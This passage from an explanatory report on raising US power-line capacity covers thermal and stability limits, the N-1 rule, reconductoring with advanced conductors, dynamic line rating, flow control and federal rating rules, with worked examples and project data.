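For a 230-kilovolt line with a reactance of 0.8 ohms per mile, the 45-degree limit is about 935 megawatts at a length of 50 miles, far above the 408 megawatts that Drake wire can carry without overheating. At 200 miles, the limit is only about 234 megawatts. Replacing the Drake with wire that can carry twice the current would barely change that limit, because reactance depends mainly on how the wires are spaced and bundled. Raising the voltage to 345 kilovolts would allow 2.25 times the power at the same reactance, but a higher voltage usually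 requires bigger towers and new substation equipment.

There is no exact length at which heat stops being the main limit. Jones and colleagues used 100 kilometers as the cutoff, while according to the 2013 paper, stability takes over beyond 250. Voltage drop often matters between those lengths. Weather sensors can't raise the voltage or stability limits, but equipment that supports the voltage or cancels part of the line's reactance can.

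### The equipment at each end

Substation equipment can also limit a circuit before the wire does. PJM's list of such equipment includes switches, circuit breakers, transformers and relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault. The whole circuit is limited to the lowest rating among its parts. Metal fittings along the route can also set the limit, and PJM warns against running hot wire through fittings made for cooler wire.

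Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, installed sensors on a line with a static summer rating of 142 MVA. In T&D World's *One Year Later* (2025), a manager at the cooperative and an executive of its sensor supplier report that the wire could carry an average of 211 MVA in the summer of 2024, but that connected equipment owned by another utility capped the line at 173 MVA. The cooperative could use only 31 of the extra 69 MVA. Both writers have an interest in promoting the technology, which makes their account of its limits more credible.

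Researchers often lack equipment ratings for individual lines, so they use a general cap instead. Jones and colleagues capped weather-based ratings at 1.3 times the original static rating to account for equipment, voltage and stability limits. They report that other studies use caps of up to 1.5 times.

### Surviving the loss of any one element

Lightning, a fallen tree or a failed transformer can knock out part of the grid without warning. The power then shifts to the remaining paths faster than an operator can react. North American reliability rules therefore require operators to run the system so that it can lose any one major element without overloading the others. Engineers call this the N-1 rule because the grid must work with all its elements minus one.

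Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 408 megawatts, are the only connection between a power plant and a city. Together they could carry 816 megawatts, but if one failed at that load, the other would have to carry all 816 and would soon overheat. The operator can therefore send only 408 megawatts over the pair. On a normal day each line carries half its limit, and the rest is held in reserve in case the other line fails.

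The rule can also prevent an upgrade from raising the safe total. If the owner doubles the capacity of one of the two lines, the total stays at 408 megawatts, because the upgraded line might be the one that fails. The total rises only when the owner upgrades both.

Emergency ratings relax the rule slightly. PJM allows a line to exceed its normal rating for up to 24 hours after a failure, though its operators try to bring the load back down within four. For these ratings, PJM assumes a slight wind instead of still air and accepts a 1% risk that the real wind is weaker. Its engineers calculated that in weaker wind, one common 230-kilovolt wire could run about 30°C too hot and sag about 2 feet lower than planned, which is within the 3-foot margin. If each line in the example had an emergency rating of 450 megawatts, the pair could carry a total of 450 megawatts.

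Planners test the rule on computer models by removing one element at a time. *A Comprehensive Test System for Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) describes a model grid that keeps its lines below their static ratings even after a single failure. The model caps the load on each line at 80% of its thermal limit.

### How one full line limits a network

Even with every line in service, one full line can limit how much power a whole network can carry. The size of this effect can be calculated for a simple grid with three points, A, B and C. A power plant at A supplies customers at C, and nobody produces or uses power at B. One line runs directly from A to C, and two others connect A to B and B to C. All three lines have the same reactance. The limit is 100 megawatts on A–C and 80 on each of the others.

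Power from A reaches C by both routes. The route through B is two lines long, so it has twice the reactance of the direct line and carries half as much power. Two-thirds of the power therefore takes the direct line and one-third goes through B, regardless of how much each line can safely carry.

| Line | Limit | Flow if A sends 150 MW | Flow if A sends 180 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 100 MW | 100 MW | 120 MW |
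| A–B | 80 MW | 50 MW | 60 MW |
| B–C | 80 MW | 50 MW | 60 MW |

The two routes have a combined limit of 180 megawatts, but sending that much would overload the direct line by 20 megawatts. A can send at most 150 megawatts, which leaves 30 megawatts of capacity on the lines through B that can't be used unless someone changes how the power divides between the routes.

The 150-megawatt limit applies while all three lines are working. Without higher emergency ratings, the N-1 rule would hold the operator to 80 megawatts, because losing the direct line would force all the power through B.

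In the example, the 100 and 80 megawatts are ratings of single lines, while the 150 is a transfer capacity. A gain in either measure can meet SPARK's 50% benchmark for physical upgrades, because the Department of Energy worded it as "power-carrying or transfer capability". New wire on A–B could raise that line's limit from 80 to 120 megawatts, a 50% gain, but A could still send C no more than 150.

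## Replacing the wires on existing lines

Where heat limits how much power a line can carry, its owner can raise the limit by installing wire that tolerates more heat or produces less of it. Reconductoring, which puts the new wire on the existing towers, can make sense even on a fairly new line. In 2018 Black Hills Energy rewired a five-year-old line in Cheyenne, Wyoming, because data centers in the area needed more power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Conductor Use Case Studies* (2023) includes this project among many others and covers 44 utilities.

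### The standard wire and its replacements

The standard steel-cored wire, called aluminum conductor steel reinforced (ACSR), has changed little in a century. It is cheap, hard to damage and familiar to line crews, but its aluminum weakens when hot. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Conductor Scan Report* (2023) gives 93°C as the wire's highest temperature for continuous use.

In most of the replacement wires, the core holds the wire up. As the wire heats, the aluminum lengthens faster than the core and goes slack. After that, the sag depends mainly on how much the core expands. When warmed by 150°C, a 900-foot steel core lengthens by about 19 inches, a ceramic-fiber core by about 10 inches, and a carbon-fiber core by much less.

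The cheapest replacement is ACSS (aluminum conductor steel supported). It keeps the steel core but uses aluminum softened at the factory, so heat can't weaken it further. ACSS dates from the 1970s and can run at up to 250°C, but at that temperature it sags more than ACSR does at its own limit. Manufacturers now offer stronger steel cores, which let crews pull the wire tighter if the towers can withstand the extra tension.

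Composite cores reduce the sag. 3M's ACCR has a core of ceramic fibers set in aluminum, while CTC Global's ACCC has carbon and glass fibers set in epoxy. Because carbon fiber is lighter and stronger than steel, ACCC can hold about 28% more aluminum than standard wire of the same diameter without weighing more, according to *Untapped Energy Efficiency Benefits of High-Performance Conductors* (White, 2026). Two newer designs are meant to make carbon cores less fragile. TS Conductor encloses the core in an aluminum tube, and Southwire's C7 has seven separate carbon strands, so a break in one strand does not cut the whole core.

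Other low-sag wires have a core of invar, a nickel-iron alloy that expands very little, or a gap between the core and the aluminum that lets crews tighten the core alone. An Austrian utility used invar-core wire to meet the N-1 rule on a 220-kilovolt line, according to a project list from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

Idaho National Laboratory asked American manufacturers what they would hang in place of Drake, the common ACSR wire. The percentages compare each wire with Drake:

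| Wire | Core | Highest continuous temperature | Sag at that temperature | Current | Resistance at 20°C | Resistance at highest temperature | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSR (Drake) | Steel | 93°C | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ACSS | Steel | 250°C | More | 174% | 97% | 146% | 108% |
| ACCR | Ceramic fiber | 210°C | No more | 158% | 94% | 129% | Not given |
| C7 | Carbon strands | 180°C | No more | 153% | 82% | 106% | Not given |
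| ACCC | Carbon and glass fiber | 180°C | No more | 165% | 77% | 99% | 237% |
| TS | Carbon fiber in an aluminum tube | 180°C | No more | 168% | 75% | 96% | Not given |

None of these wires quite doubles the current, though manufacturers often advertise twice the capacity. A ceramic coating that sheds heat faster can add as much as 25%. It brings ACCC to 186% and a larger ACSS wire to 218%, though the ACSS wire weighs 21% more than Drake.

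White compared the sag of ACSS and ACCC wires of Drake's diameter for a 115-kilovolt line. At their highest temperatures, the ACSS would sag 21 feet and the ACCC 12 feet. White wrote the paper for a renewable energy trade group and used CTC Global's software, so the comparison isn't independent.

Utilities still prefer conductors with steel cores. Of the 44 utilities that Idaho National Laboratory profiled, 95% had used or planned to use steel-core ACSS, compared with 41% for ACCR and 34% for ACCC, which both have composite cores.

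### How a reconductoring job works

1. **Inspect the towers.** Engineers look for rust, rot and weak foundations. In Connecticut, a subsidiary of the utility company Avangrid considered rewiring a line that dates from 1924. An inspection found that many towers and foundations needed significant work, so the company chose to rebuild the line.
2. **Choose the wire.** It must clear the ground on the hottest day and under the heaviest ice, without pulling too hard on the towers. Standard ACCC stretches more than ACSR under ice, so CTC Global also sells a stiffer version.
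3. **Plan the outages.** The owner and the grid operator agree on when the line can be out of service, preferably in a season of low demand.
4. **String the new wire.** Crews usually rest the old wire on pulleys, attach the new wire to its end and winch it through. They then tighten the new wire to the planned sag and clamp it in place. A sharp bend can crack a composite core.
5. **Fit the new hardware.** Hydraulic presses with a force of up to 100 tons squeeze metal sleeves onto the ends of the wires to join them. 3M requires crews to x-ray the joints on ACCR. CTC Global sells a version of ACCC with optical fibers in its core, which crews can use to check for breaks.
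6. **Upgrade the substations.** The owner replaces any equipment that would hold the circuit below the new wire's limit.
7. **Re-rate the line.** Engineers calculate the new limit, and the grid operator puts it into its models. The owner may choose a temperature below the wire's maximum to reduce losses. Oncor, a Texas utility, designed one ACSS line for 180°C and later found that it could allow 200°C without too much sag.

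### A completed job in South Texas

American Electric Power (AEP) carried out one of the largest US reconductoring projects on two 345-kilovolt lines into the Lower Rio Grande Valley. During a freeze in February 2011, the region needed more power than its lines could safely import, and operators had to cut off 300 megawatts of demand. The two 345-kilovolt lines were too important to switch off for long, so AEP decided to rewire them while they carried power.

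An AEP manager describes the method in T&D World's *AEP Raises Transmission Capacity*. A line has three phases, each with its own wire or bundle of wires. Crews moved an outer phase onto temporary structures beside the line and strung new wire in the empty position. They transferred the middle phase's current to the new wire, replaced the middle phase's wire, and then did the same with the last phase. They still needed a one-month outage on the first section, mainly for new hardware.

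Planning began in 2011 and AEP finished in 2015. The lines total 240 miles but needed 1,440 miles of ACCC, because each line has three phases with two wires per phase. Each line's normal summer rating rose 75%, from 1,769 to 3,099 amperes, or from about 1,060 to 1,850 MVA.

The manufacturer, CTC Global, reports in *American Electric Power Doubles Capacity, Saves Time and Money* that capacity "nearly doubled". EUCI's *U.S. DOE launches $1.9 billion program to add advanced technologies* puts the gain at 40%. AEP's figure of 75% is for the wire alone. Each line is 120 miles long, so voltage may limit how much power it can carry before heat does, and the usable gain could well be closer to 40%.

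The new wire did not permanently meet the valley's needs. AEP's original plan also included a new line from Laredo. After the winter storms of 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, endorsed further construction, and AEP's *Rio Grande Valley (RGV) Transmission Improvements Project* describes plans for about 190 more miles of 345-kilovolt line by the end of 2026.

Accounts of a Montana-Dakota Utilities project in North Dakota differ, which is another reason to check reported gains. Idaho National Laboratory says the project covered 60 miles and used wire with three times the capacity of other wire the same size. *Why advanced conductors are key to affordable grid modernization*, an industry post on Energy Central, reports 11 miles and a 78% increase in current. Both say the utility saved $1.8 million and finished a year early.

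### Cost and time compared with rebuilding and new lines

A rebuild replaces the towers as well as the wires, usually on the same route. It costs more and takes longer, but it can add a second circuit or raise the voltage. According to Idaho National Laboratory, going from 115 to 345 kilovolts with high-temperature wire can multiply a line's capacity by 12 or more. The right of way may have to widen from 100 feet to 150.

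The costs of individual jobs vary widely:

| Job | Length | Total cost | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconductoring, NV Energy, around 2009 | 13 miles | $4 million | $0.3 million |
| 230-kilovolt rebuild, from White | 21.8 miles | $63.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 230-kilovolt rebuild, from White | 13.7 miles | $51 million | $3.7 million |
| 345-kilovolt rebuild, AEP, Oklahoma | 70 miles | $260 million | $3.7 million |
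| New 230-kilovolt line, from White | 9.4 miles | $60.4 million | $6.4 million |

The table exaggerates the advantage of reconductoring because NV Energy's figure is in old prices and for a small line, while the others are recent estimates that utilities made before construction. White took three of those estimates from applications for state permits.

NV Energy's own comparison is fairer because it concerns a single line. The company needed to raise the limit between Reno and Carson City from 350 to 1,000 amperes. It estimated that a full rebuild would cost twice the $4 million it spent on ACCC. The line's old wire was thin copper, which explains the unusually large gain. NV Energy could also treat the job as maintenance, so it didn't need a new permit.

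*Accelerating transmission capacity expansion by using advanced conductors in existing right-of-way* (Chojkiewicz, Paliwal and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) compared standard costs instead. Its estimate for a new line added up land, permits, steel towers, wire, installation and overheads. Its estimate for reconductoring left out the land and tower costs and subtracted the scrap value of the old aluminum. Reconductoring came to less than half the cost per mile of a new line, excluding substation work, and data from completed projects in Europe and the United States supported this. Idaho National Laboratory puts reconductoring at about a third of the cost of a new line, but EPRI warns that proprietary wires can bring the cost close to that of a new line.

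Replacing a line's wires with ACCC adds about 65% to the route's capacity, by Idaho National Laboratory's figures, whereas building a new line with the same standard wire adds 100%. If replacing the wires costs half as much per mile, each added megawatt costs about 77% as much as on the new line, a much smaller saving than the usual per-mile comparison suggests.

The saving in time is clearer. According to *Contingency-Aware Nodal Optimal Power Investments with High Temporal Resolution* (2025), a paper on grid planning, reconductoring takes 1.5 to 3 years, while new lines often take 5 to 15. Permits account for much of the difference. *Amping Up the Grid* (Kelly, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal permits take an average of 4.3 years for transmission lines that need them. Virginia and Illinois do not require the usual state siting permit for reconductoring, according to the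 Niskanen Center's *Transmission is the problem, reconductoring is part of the solution*.

Rebuilds fall in between. The Oklahoma line AEP plans to rebuild had 22 outages between 2019 and 2024 (OK Energy Today, *AEP to Rebuild $260 Million Oklahoma Transmission Line*, 2025). AEP sought approval for the rebuild in late 2025 and expects to finish by the end of 2029 (OK Energy Today, *AEP files Oklahoma request for $260M transmission rebuild*, 2025).

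### How much reconductoring could add nationwide

Chojkiewicz and colleagues estimated the effects of letting utilities rewire any of about 53,000 US line segments of 100 kilovolts or more. They calculated each segment's capacity from its voltage and length, and estimated the cost of replacing its wire with ACCC. They then added rewiring as an option in a model that divides the country into 134 zones and finds the cheapest mix of power plants, storage and transmission through 2050.

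The study ran the model with and without reconductoring, and with and without a limit on new lines. The limit held construction to its average pace from 2010 to 2021, to reflect the difficulty of getting permits and agreeing on who pays.

With that limit, reconductoring provided more than 80% of the new capacity between zones by 2035. Total new capacity was nearly four times what new lines alone could add, for only slightly more investment. Even without the limit, reconductoring provided 66% of the new capacity because it was cheaper. It also lowered the cost of generation and transmission by 3–4%, saving $85 billion by 2035 and $180 billion by 2050.

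The researchers assumed that ACCC doubles a line's thermal limit, which is more than most of the evidence supports. Idaho National Laboratory found a gain of 65% and AEP got 75%. White found gains of 42–64% in four designs that replaced ACSR with ACCC within the same limits on sag and tension. The savings also depend on tax credits for wind and solar power that Congress has since cut back, and on there being no coal plants after 2035 and almost no new gas plants.

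Other choices made the estimate more cautious. Chojkiewicz and colleagues included the cost of a new substation in reconductoring projects, although upgrading the existing one is often enough. Their headline figures also leave out lines within zones, which are shorter and about 20% cheaper to rewire.

The model's biggest simplification is replacing the real network with about 300 paths between zones. As a result, it can't show whether one full line would limit how much power other lines could carry, or whether the grid could keep running after a failure. Chojkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend detailed studies before utilities rewire lines on a large scale.

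Evolved Energy Research tried to fill that gap for the Texas grid with a model that combines long-term investment with power flows and reliability limits. ClearPath, a conservative clean energy group, commissioned the work, and Kelly and colleagues published the results in August 2026. With high demand from data centers, reconductoring provided nearly 75% of the capacity added in the model by 2030. By 2040, it saved an estimated $20 billion and avoided 6,500 miles of new line. But a plan that relied only on reconductoring with the wires now on the market could fail by 2030.

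These results support Chojkiewicz and colleagues' conclusions about the next few years but give new lines a more important role. The model is still a proof of concept for a single state.

Reconductoring also can't connect places that have no line between them. *Optimal transmission expansion modestly reduces decarbonization costs of U.S. electricity* (2024) includes a scenario in which advanced conductors halve the cost of expansion, but each link's capacity can at most double and no new connections between regions are allowed. The benefits were smaller than when new connections were allowed at lower cost, and the model mostly added solar power and batteries in place of the missing lines.

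### Where reconductoring falls short

On long lines, voltage or stability usually sets the limit, so new wire alone adds little. Chojkiewicz and colleagues report that 98% of US line segments are no longer than 50 miles, but that share counts a short city link the same as a line across a state. For segments of 30 to 50 miles, their analysis adds the cost of voltage-support equipment. For longer segments, it adds new substations along the route with their own power sources, an approach they say needs more study. Lines of 500 kilovolts or more rarely benefit from new wire either, because they already have thick bundles of wire.

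Even lighter wire needs sound towers, and many other lines have towers that are too old to reuse. Idaho National Laboratory assumed that a third of US transmission mileage will need complete replacement within ten years because of age or condition. It also excluded lines that are too long, already have high-temperature wire, or use a twisted wire common in the Midwest that resists damage from wind and ice. That left about 119,000 of an estimated 600,000 miles, or 20%, as good candidates for new wire.

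Taking a busy line out of service can worsen congestion or leave too little reserve for a failure elsewhere. AEP avoided most of these problems by working on live lines, which requires specially trained crews. Where towers carry two circuits, crews can rewire one while the other stays live, though the line carries less power during the work. Physics Today's *Advanced conductors could double power flows on the grid* describes the Arizona utility Salt River Project using this method.

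Skilled crews may be harder to find than wire. SPARK's 1,500 miles would need about 4,500 miles of wire if every line had one circuit and one wire per phase, or 9,000 miles with two wires per phase. Chojkiewicz and colleagues report that more than 90,000 miles of advanced conductors have been installed worldwide, so SPARK alone is unlikely to exhaust the supply. But it will compete with other projects for crews and wire. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Boosts T&D Overhauls with SPARK Investments* counts more than $15 billion of reconductoring and rebuilding projects nationwide.

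Inexperienced crews can damage composite cores, and some lines have failed as a result. At least two utilities told Idaho National Laboratory that they would no longer install composite-core wire. Manufacturers blame poor installation and offer on-site training. The laboratory has since run its own heat and strength tests on several types (Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Conductor Testing*), which gives utilities data that doesn't come from manufacturers.

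The last drawback is wasted energy. At its highest temperature, ACSS carries 1.74 times as much current as Drake but produces about 4.4 times as much heat. ACCC carries 1.65 times as much current and produces 2.7 times as much heat. On a 20-mile, 230-kilovolt line at full load, Drake would lose about 2.4% of the power, ACCC nearly 4% and ACSS about 6%.

Lines rarely run at full load, however, partly because operators hold capacity in reserve for failures. At the same current, ACCC loses about a quarter less energy than ACSR. White calculated that the energy saved by using ACCC in eight rebuilds and new lines would be worth 1.0 to 7.3 times the extra cost of the wire. Those figures are for lines that carry the same load with either wire. A utility that rewires a line to serve a data center will send more current through it, and could lose more energy than it did with the old wire.

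## Sensors, software and devices that raise the use of existing lines

A utility can also move more power over existing lines without replacing their wires. Dynamic line rating sets a line's limit using measured and forecast weather instead of cautious assumptions, which usually raises the limit. Advanced power flow control and topology optimization shift power from full lines to ones with spare capacity, without changing the limits. SPARK's recipients plan to install such grid-enhancing technologies on about 14 times as many miles of line as they plan to rewire or rebuild.

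### Dynamic line rating

Dynamic line rating (DLR) means repeatedly solving a wire's heat balance with up-to-date weather data. PPL, the Pennsylvania utility, has used it since 2022. Its system measures wind speed, air temperature, and the temperature and sag of the wire, according to its slides for a task force at the grid operator PJM (PPL, 2022). The wire's temperature is useful because it reflects the actual cooling. With that temperature, the current, the sunlight and the air temperature, the software can solve the heat balance for the wind's effect. This works poorly on a lightly loaded line because the wire is barely warmer than the air, so a small measurement error causes a large error in the estimated wind.

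The software then calculates the highest safe current for each stretch of line. The lowest result becomes the line's rating, unless substation equipment has a lower limit. According to PPL Electric Utilities (2021), algorithms combine the measurements with weather forecasts to predict ratings for the hours ahead, the control center uses these dynamic ratings to run the grid, and a machine-learning feedback loop helps correct the forecasts.

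The gain for Drake, the common steel-cored wire, depends heavily on the hour. The table repeats the earlier static calculation and adds two other sunny hours, all with the wire at 100°C.

| | Static assumptions | Mild, windy hour | Hot, still hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 40°C (104°F) | 20°C (68°F) | 35°C (95°F) |
| Wind across the wire | 0.61 m/s (1.4 mph) | 3 m/s (6.7 mph) | None |
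| Heat lost to the air | 82.1 watts per meter | 268.6 | 47.0 |
| Heat radiated | 39.2 watts per meter | 48.0 | 41.5 |
| Heat gained from the sun | 22.5 watts per meter | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Highest current | 1,025 amperes | 1,770 amperes | 840 amperes |
| Power at 230 kilovolts | 408 MW | 705 MW | 335 MW |
| Limit adjusted for air temperature only | 408 MW | 478 MW | 427 MW |

In the windy hour, the standard's second wind formula applies because it gives the higher result: Qwind = 0.754 × N^0.6 × k × (Tw − Ta), with N at about 4,480. The wire sheds about three times as much net heat as under the static assumptions. Current rises with the square root of that heat loss, so the line can carry 73% more power.

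In the still hour, the limit is 18% below the static rating, even though the air is cooler than that rating assumes, because the only moving air is what rises from the hot wire. If operators loaded the line to its full static rating, the wire would heat to about 120°C and sag lower than its designers intended. With DLR, operators would know to send less power.

The last row shows an ambient-adjusted rating, which changes with the air temperature but keeps the assumed wind. In the still hour, the air is 5°C cooler than assumed, so this rating rises to 427 megawatts, but the wire can safely carry only 335.

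### Forecasts, error margins and firm capacity

Grid operators decide a day ahead which power plants to start, so they need tomorrow's line ratings as well as today's. Air temperature is fairly easy to forecast, but wind near the ground is much harder because it changes over short distances, and a hill or a row of trees can shelter part of a line.

Suppose an operator expects the mild, windy hour and schedules 705 megawatts, but the wind reaches only 0.61 meters per second, so the line can safely carry only 478 megawatts. The wire takes several minutes to heat up, which gives the operator some time to reduce the flow, usually by running a more expensive plant on the receiving side. If no plant there can respond in time, the operator may have to cut off customers.

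Operators can leave a margin for such errors. *Integrating Conductor Health into Dynamic Line Rating and Unit Commitment*, a 2025 study that simulates a simplified Texas grid, uses only 80% of each forecast rating. For each hour, it also takes the lowest rating among the 3-by-3-kilometer squares a line crosses. But in the Drake example, an 80% rule would still allow 564 megawatts, 86 more than the wire could carry. The simulation never lets a rating fall below the static one, so it leaves out the hot, windless hours when a line should carry less than its static rating.

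A fixed margin wastes capacity on some days and is too small on others. *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* (2025) argues that single-value forecasts often miss a line's true capacity and increase operating risk. It proposes a machine-learning model that forecasts the probability of different ratings. An operator could then use, for example, the rating that a line has a 95% chance of exceeding. The margin would be wider when the forecast is less certain, such as in unsettled weather.

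Better forecasts don't increase a line's capacity when there is little wind. Planners care most about firm capacity, which they can count on in the hours of greatest need, and those hours often come in hot weather with little wind. A line that averages 30% above its static rating may have no extra capacity in such an hour. A utility that relied on that average to connect a steady 100-megawatt data center would need another source of power for those hours, or an agreement that the data center would use less.

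DLR is better suited to reducing congestion, because each extra megawatt saves money whenever it is available. It also suits lines from wind farms, since the wind that turns the turbines often cools the wires.

### PPL's dynamic ratings since 2022

PPL began with three 230-kilovolt circuits. Two run between Susquehanna and Harwood and one between Juniata and Cumberland. PPL projected that congestion on them would cost $23.5 million in 2025, and compared three solutions:

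| Option | Time needed | Outages | Cost | Added capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wires | 2–3 years | Extended | $0.5 million per mile | 34% |
| Full rebuild | 3–5 years | Extended | $2–3 million per mile | 106% |
| Dynamic line rating | About 1 year | None | Less than $1 million in total | 10–30% |

PPL chose dynamic line rating (DLR) and started using it on October 6, 2022. Its real-time and forecast ratings have since been used to keep the grid reliable and run the power market, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *PPL Electric Utilities activates dynamic line rating*.

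PPL (2022) warned in slides from that July that line ratings might sometimes look fixed because other equipment was more restrictive than the wires. It planned to replace the limiting components on the Susquehanna–Harwood circuits that fall.

PPL's best-known result, a saving of $23 million a year, looks like a forecast based on DLR removing all the congestion on these lines. Quier, who was PPL's vice president for transmission and substations, says in *DLR From the Utility Perspective* (2023) that DLR "eliminated" that much in annual congestion costs. But the figure nearly matches the congestion cost that PPL had projected for 2025. The real saving could be large, but measuring it would require comparing actual congestion with an estimate of congestion without DLR.

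Accounts of the capacity gain also differ. PPL had expected an average of almost 30%, based on past temperatures and wind speeds. In T&D World's *Dynamic Line Ratings* (2025), PPL staff and a representative of its supplier, Ampacimon, report that the system outperformed the early modeling. But Ampacimon's own web page, *Success stories*, gives a gain of "up to 16%". Different baselines may explain some of the gap, because a gain over an ambient-adjusted rating is usually smaller than one over a fixed seasonal rating. PPL's planning range of 10–30% includes SPARK's 25% benchmark for software and operational changes.

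The cost advantage is easier to accept. Quier compares a $250,000 DLR system with an estimated $50 million rebuild. If the rebuild had increased capacity by 106%, each percentage point would have cost nearly $500,000. With DLR, each point costs between $8,000 and $25,000, though the added capacity varies with the weather.

PPL Electric Utilities liked the results enough to expand its use of dynamic line ratings (DLR). Its *PPL DLR Additions* (2023) lists five more 230-kilovolt lines, with sensors due in December 2023 and full use by mid-2024.

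### Great River Energy's first year

Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, published 12 months of results in 2025 with its sensor supplier, Heimdall Power. Their deployment covers ten transmission lines. T&D World reports that it provided up to 63% more capacity on hot summer evenings, when demand is highest. That is the largest gain, and a planner would need to know the smallest gain on those evenings.

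The projected savings are much smaller than PPL's in Pennsylvania. Great River Energy and Heimdall Power's *From Pilot to Proof* projects $3.175 million in avoided congestion costs over five years, or about $635,000 a year. PPL's figure is about 36 times as high for fewer than a third as many lines. Both are company projections, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large rating gain saves little money on a line that is rarely full. Equipment limits also reduced the usable gain on at least one of Great River Energy's lines.

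Arizona Public Service expected a smaller gain from DLR, with congested lines carrying 10–15% more load, according to North American Clean Energy's *Department of Energy Funds Five More Grid Enhancing Technologies Projects*.

### Advanced power flow control

Flow-control devices change a line's effective reactance, which changes how power divides among parallel routes. In the earlier three-point network, the direct line from A to C reached its limit of 100 megawatts while the lines through B still had spare capacity, which capped the total at 150 megawatts.

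If the direct line has a reactance of X and each of the others has a reactance of 1, the direct line's share of the power is:

**Share = 2 ÷ (2 + X)**

| Reactance of the direct line | Share on the direct line | Most that A can send | Flow on the direct line | Flow through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% | 150 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| 1.3 | 61% | 165 MW | 100 MW | 65 MW |
| 1.6 | 56% | 180 MW | 100 MW | 80 MW |
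| 2.0 | 50% | 160 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |

At 1.6 times the original reactance, both routes are full and A can send 180 megawatts, a 20% gain with no new wire. Beyond that, too much power goes through B and the total falls. The best setting depends on which lines are full, so operators need to adjust it as conditions change.

For decades, utilities have used special transformers and fixed coils to shift power between lines. Newer devices use power electronics to add a small voltage a quarter of a cycle out of step with the current, which has the same effect as extra reactance. For example, a 50-mile, 230-kilovolt line might have a reactance of 40 ohms. Raising that reactance by 60% adds 24 ohms. At 100 megawatts, the current is about 250 amperes, so the device has to add about 6,000 volts on each phase, less than 5% of the phase's normal voltage.

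The same device can also cancel reactance. Lowering the total reactance of the route through B from 2 to 1.25 would produce the same 100–80 split. On long lines, canceling reactance is often the better choice because it also improves voltage and stability.

To choose a setting, control-room software uses the grid's current state to calculate the flow on every line, now and after each possible failure. Operators then send the setting to the device or let the device hold the line's flow at a target.

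A network with flow control must still meet the N-1 rule on surviving a failure. If the direct line failed, A could still send only 80 megawatts, whatever the device's setting. The devices are more useful on networks with several routes, where they can steer power toward lines that still have spare capacity after a failure.

Avista Utilities and Idaho Power planned a project of this kind on the four lines between Idaho and the Northwest, with help from an earlier GRIP grant. North American Clean Energy reports that SmartValve flow controllers would balance the lines and that only one line would need extensive construction. At the planning stage, the companies estimated that the devices and construction together would add about 635 megawatts of transfer capacity.

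### Topology optimization

Operators can also redirect power by opening circuit breakers, which takes a line out of service or separates the lines that meet at a substation. Switching off a weak line can let the network carry more power if that line was limiting how much stronger lines could carry.

Suppose the direct line in the three-point network could carry only 40 megawatts, while the two lines through B could each carry 100. With all three in service, the direct line takes two-thirds of the power and reaches its limit when A sends 60 megawatts. If the operator switches the direct line off, A can send 100 megawatts through B.

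But this leaves C with only one route from A. If either remaining line failed, C would lose all its power from A, whereas the direct line could have kept 40 megawatts flowing. Under the N-1 rule, an operator should reject this switch unless C has another source of power. On a larger network, some switches relieve a full line and still leave enough routes to keep power flowing if a line fails.

Topology optimization software searches for such switches. It starts with the position of every breaker, the output of each power plant, demand at each point and the limits on the lines. Switching 20 lines on or off allows more than a million combinations, so the software first estimates which ones would relieve the full line. It then checks the best candidates in detail for overloads, voltage problems and the effects of losing another element.

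The result is a short list of switching actions. An engineer reviews the list, then the operator arranges the chosen action with the line's owner. The operator reverses it when conditions change. Operators have long done this by hand for familiar trouble spots, using written guides. Software lets them search more widely and respond to situations the guides don't cover.

Topology optimization costs little because it uses existing breakers, though frequent switching wears them out faster. Its gains are hard to promise because a switching change that helps one afternoon may be useless or unsafe the next. Like DLR, it is therefore better suited to saving money than to guaranteeing service to a new customer.

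### Why utilities have been slow to adopt these technologies

A regulated utility earns a return on its rate base, the money it has invested in its system. If shareholders provide half of that money and regulators allow them a 10% return, PPL's $50 million rebuild would earn shareholders about $2.5 million in its first year, while the $250,000 DLR system would earn them $12,500. Any saving on congestion would go mainly to customers, because utilities generally pass on what they pay for power.

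The utility and the grid operator also take on the risk, since they are responsible for the outage if a forecast is wrong and a wire sags into a tree. A static rating is easy to defend afterward, even if it cost customers money every day.

Bringing new data into a control room can also be difficult. PPL's staff told T&D World that installing sensors was fairly simple, but connecting them to the control system and making sure the data was reliable and secure took more work. The ratings directly affect how much power flows, so the system had to meet national cybersecurity standards from the start. PPL runs it on its own premises. If some data is lost, the system automatically lowers the ratings, and if the whole system failed, operators would return to ambient-adjusted ratings.

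Utilities argue that these technologies often aren't worth the trouble. Even PPL says DLR does not suit every line. *Comments on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), filed by the cooperative and public utility groups NRECA, APPA and LPPC, supports advanced ratings only where they make economic sense. The groups' members are nonprofits with no shareholders who would profit from building expensive lines, so the profit motive can't fully explain their caution. It may still explain why some for-profit utilities pass over cheap options that would pay off.

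SPARK helps with only some of these problems. Paying half the cost of a $250,000 system does little to change a utility's decision. A grant is more useful for the initial work on software, security and training, which a utility can reuse. Quier reports that PPL's first installation made DLR faster and cheaper to add to other lines.

### The federal rules on line ratings

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has required ambient-adjusted ratings but not dynamic ones. *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), known as Order 881 and issued in December 2021, requires owners and operators to use ratings that reflect hourly air temperatures for near-term transmission service.

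Ampacimon told Utility Dive that ambient-adjusted ratings can increase a line's capacity by 15% to 40% over static ratings. The heat balance gives a similar range for Drake wire, from 17% on a sunny day at 20°C to 40% on a freezing night. At 40°C there is no daytime gain, because the static rating already assumes that temperature.

On March 4, 2026, PJM switched to line ratings that change with temperature. Line owners gave PJM tables that list each line's limit at different temperatures (Le, 2026, *FERC-881*). PJM selects values from these tables using regional temperature data and forecasts up to ten days ahead. Lines with dynamic line ratings (DLR) have their own forecasts, so the new system can also use these more detailed ratings.

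The original deadline was July 12, 2025, but FERC has granted many extensions:

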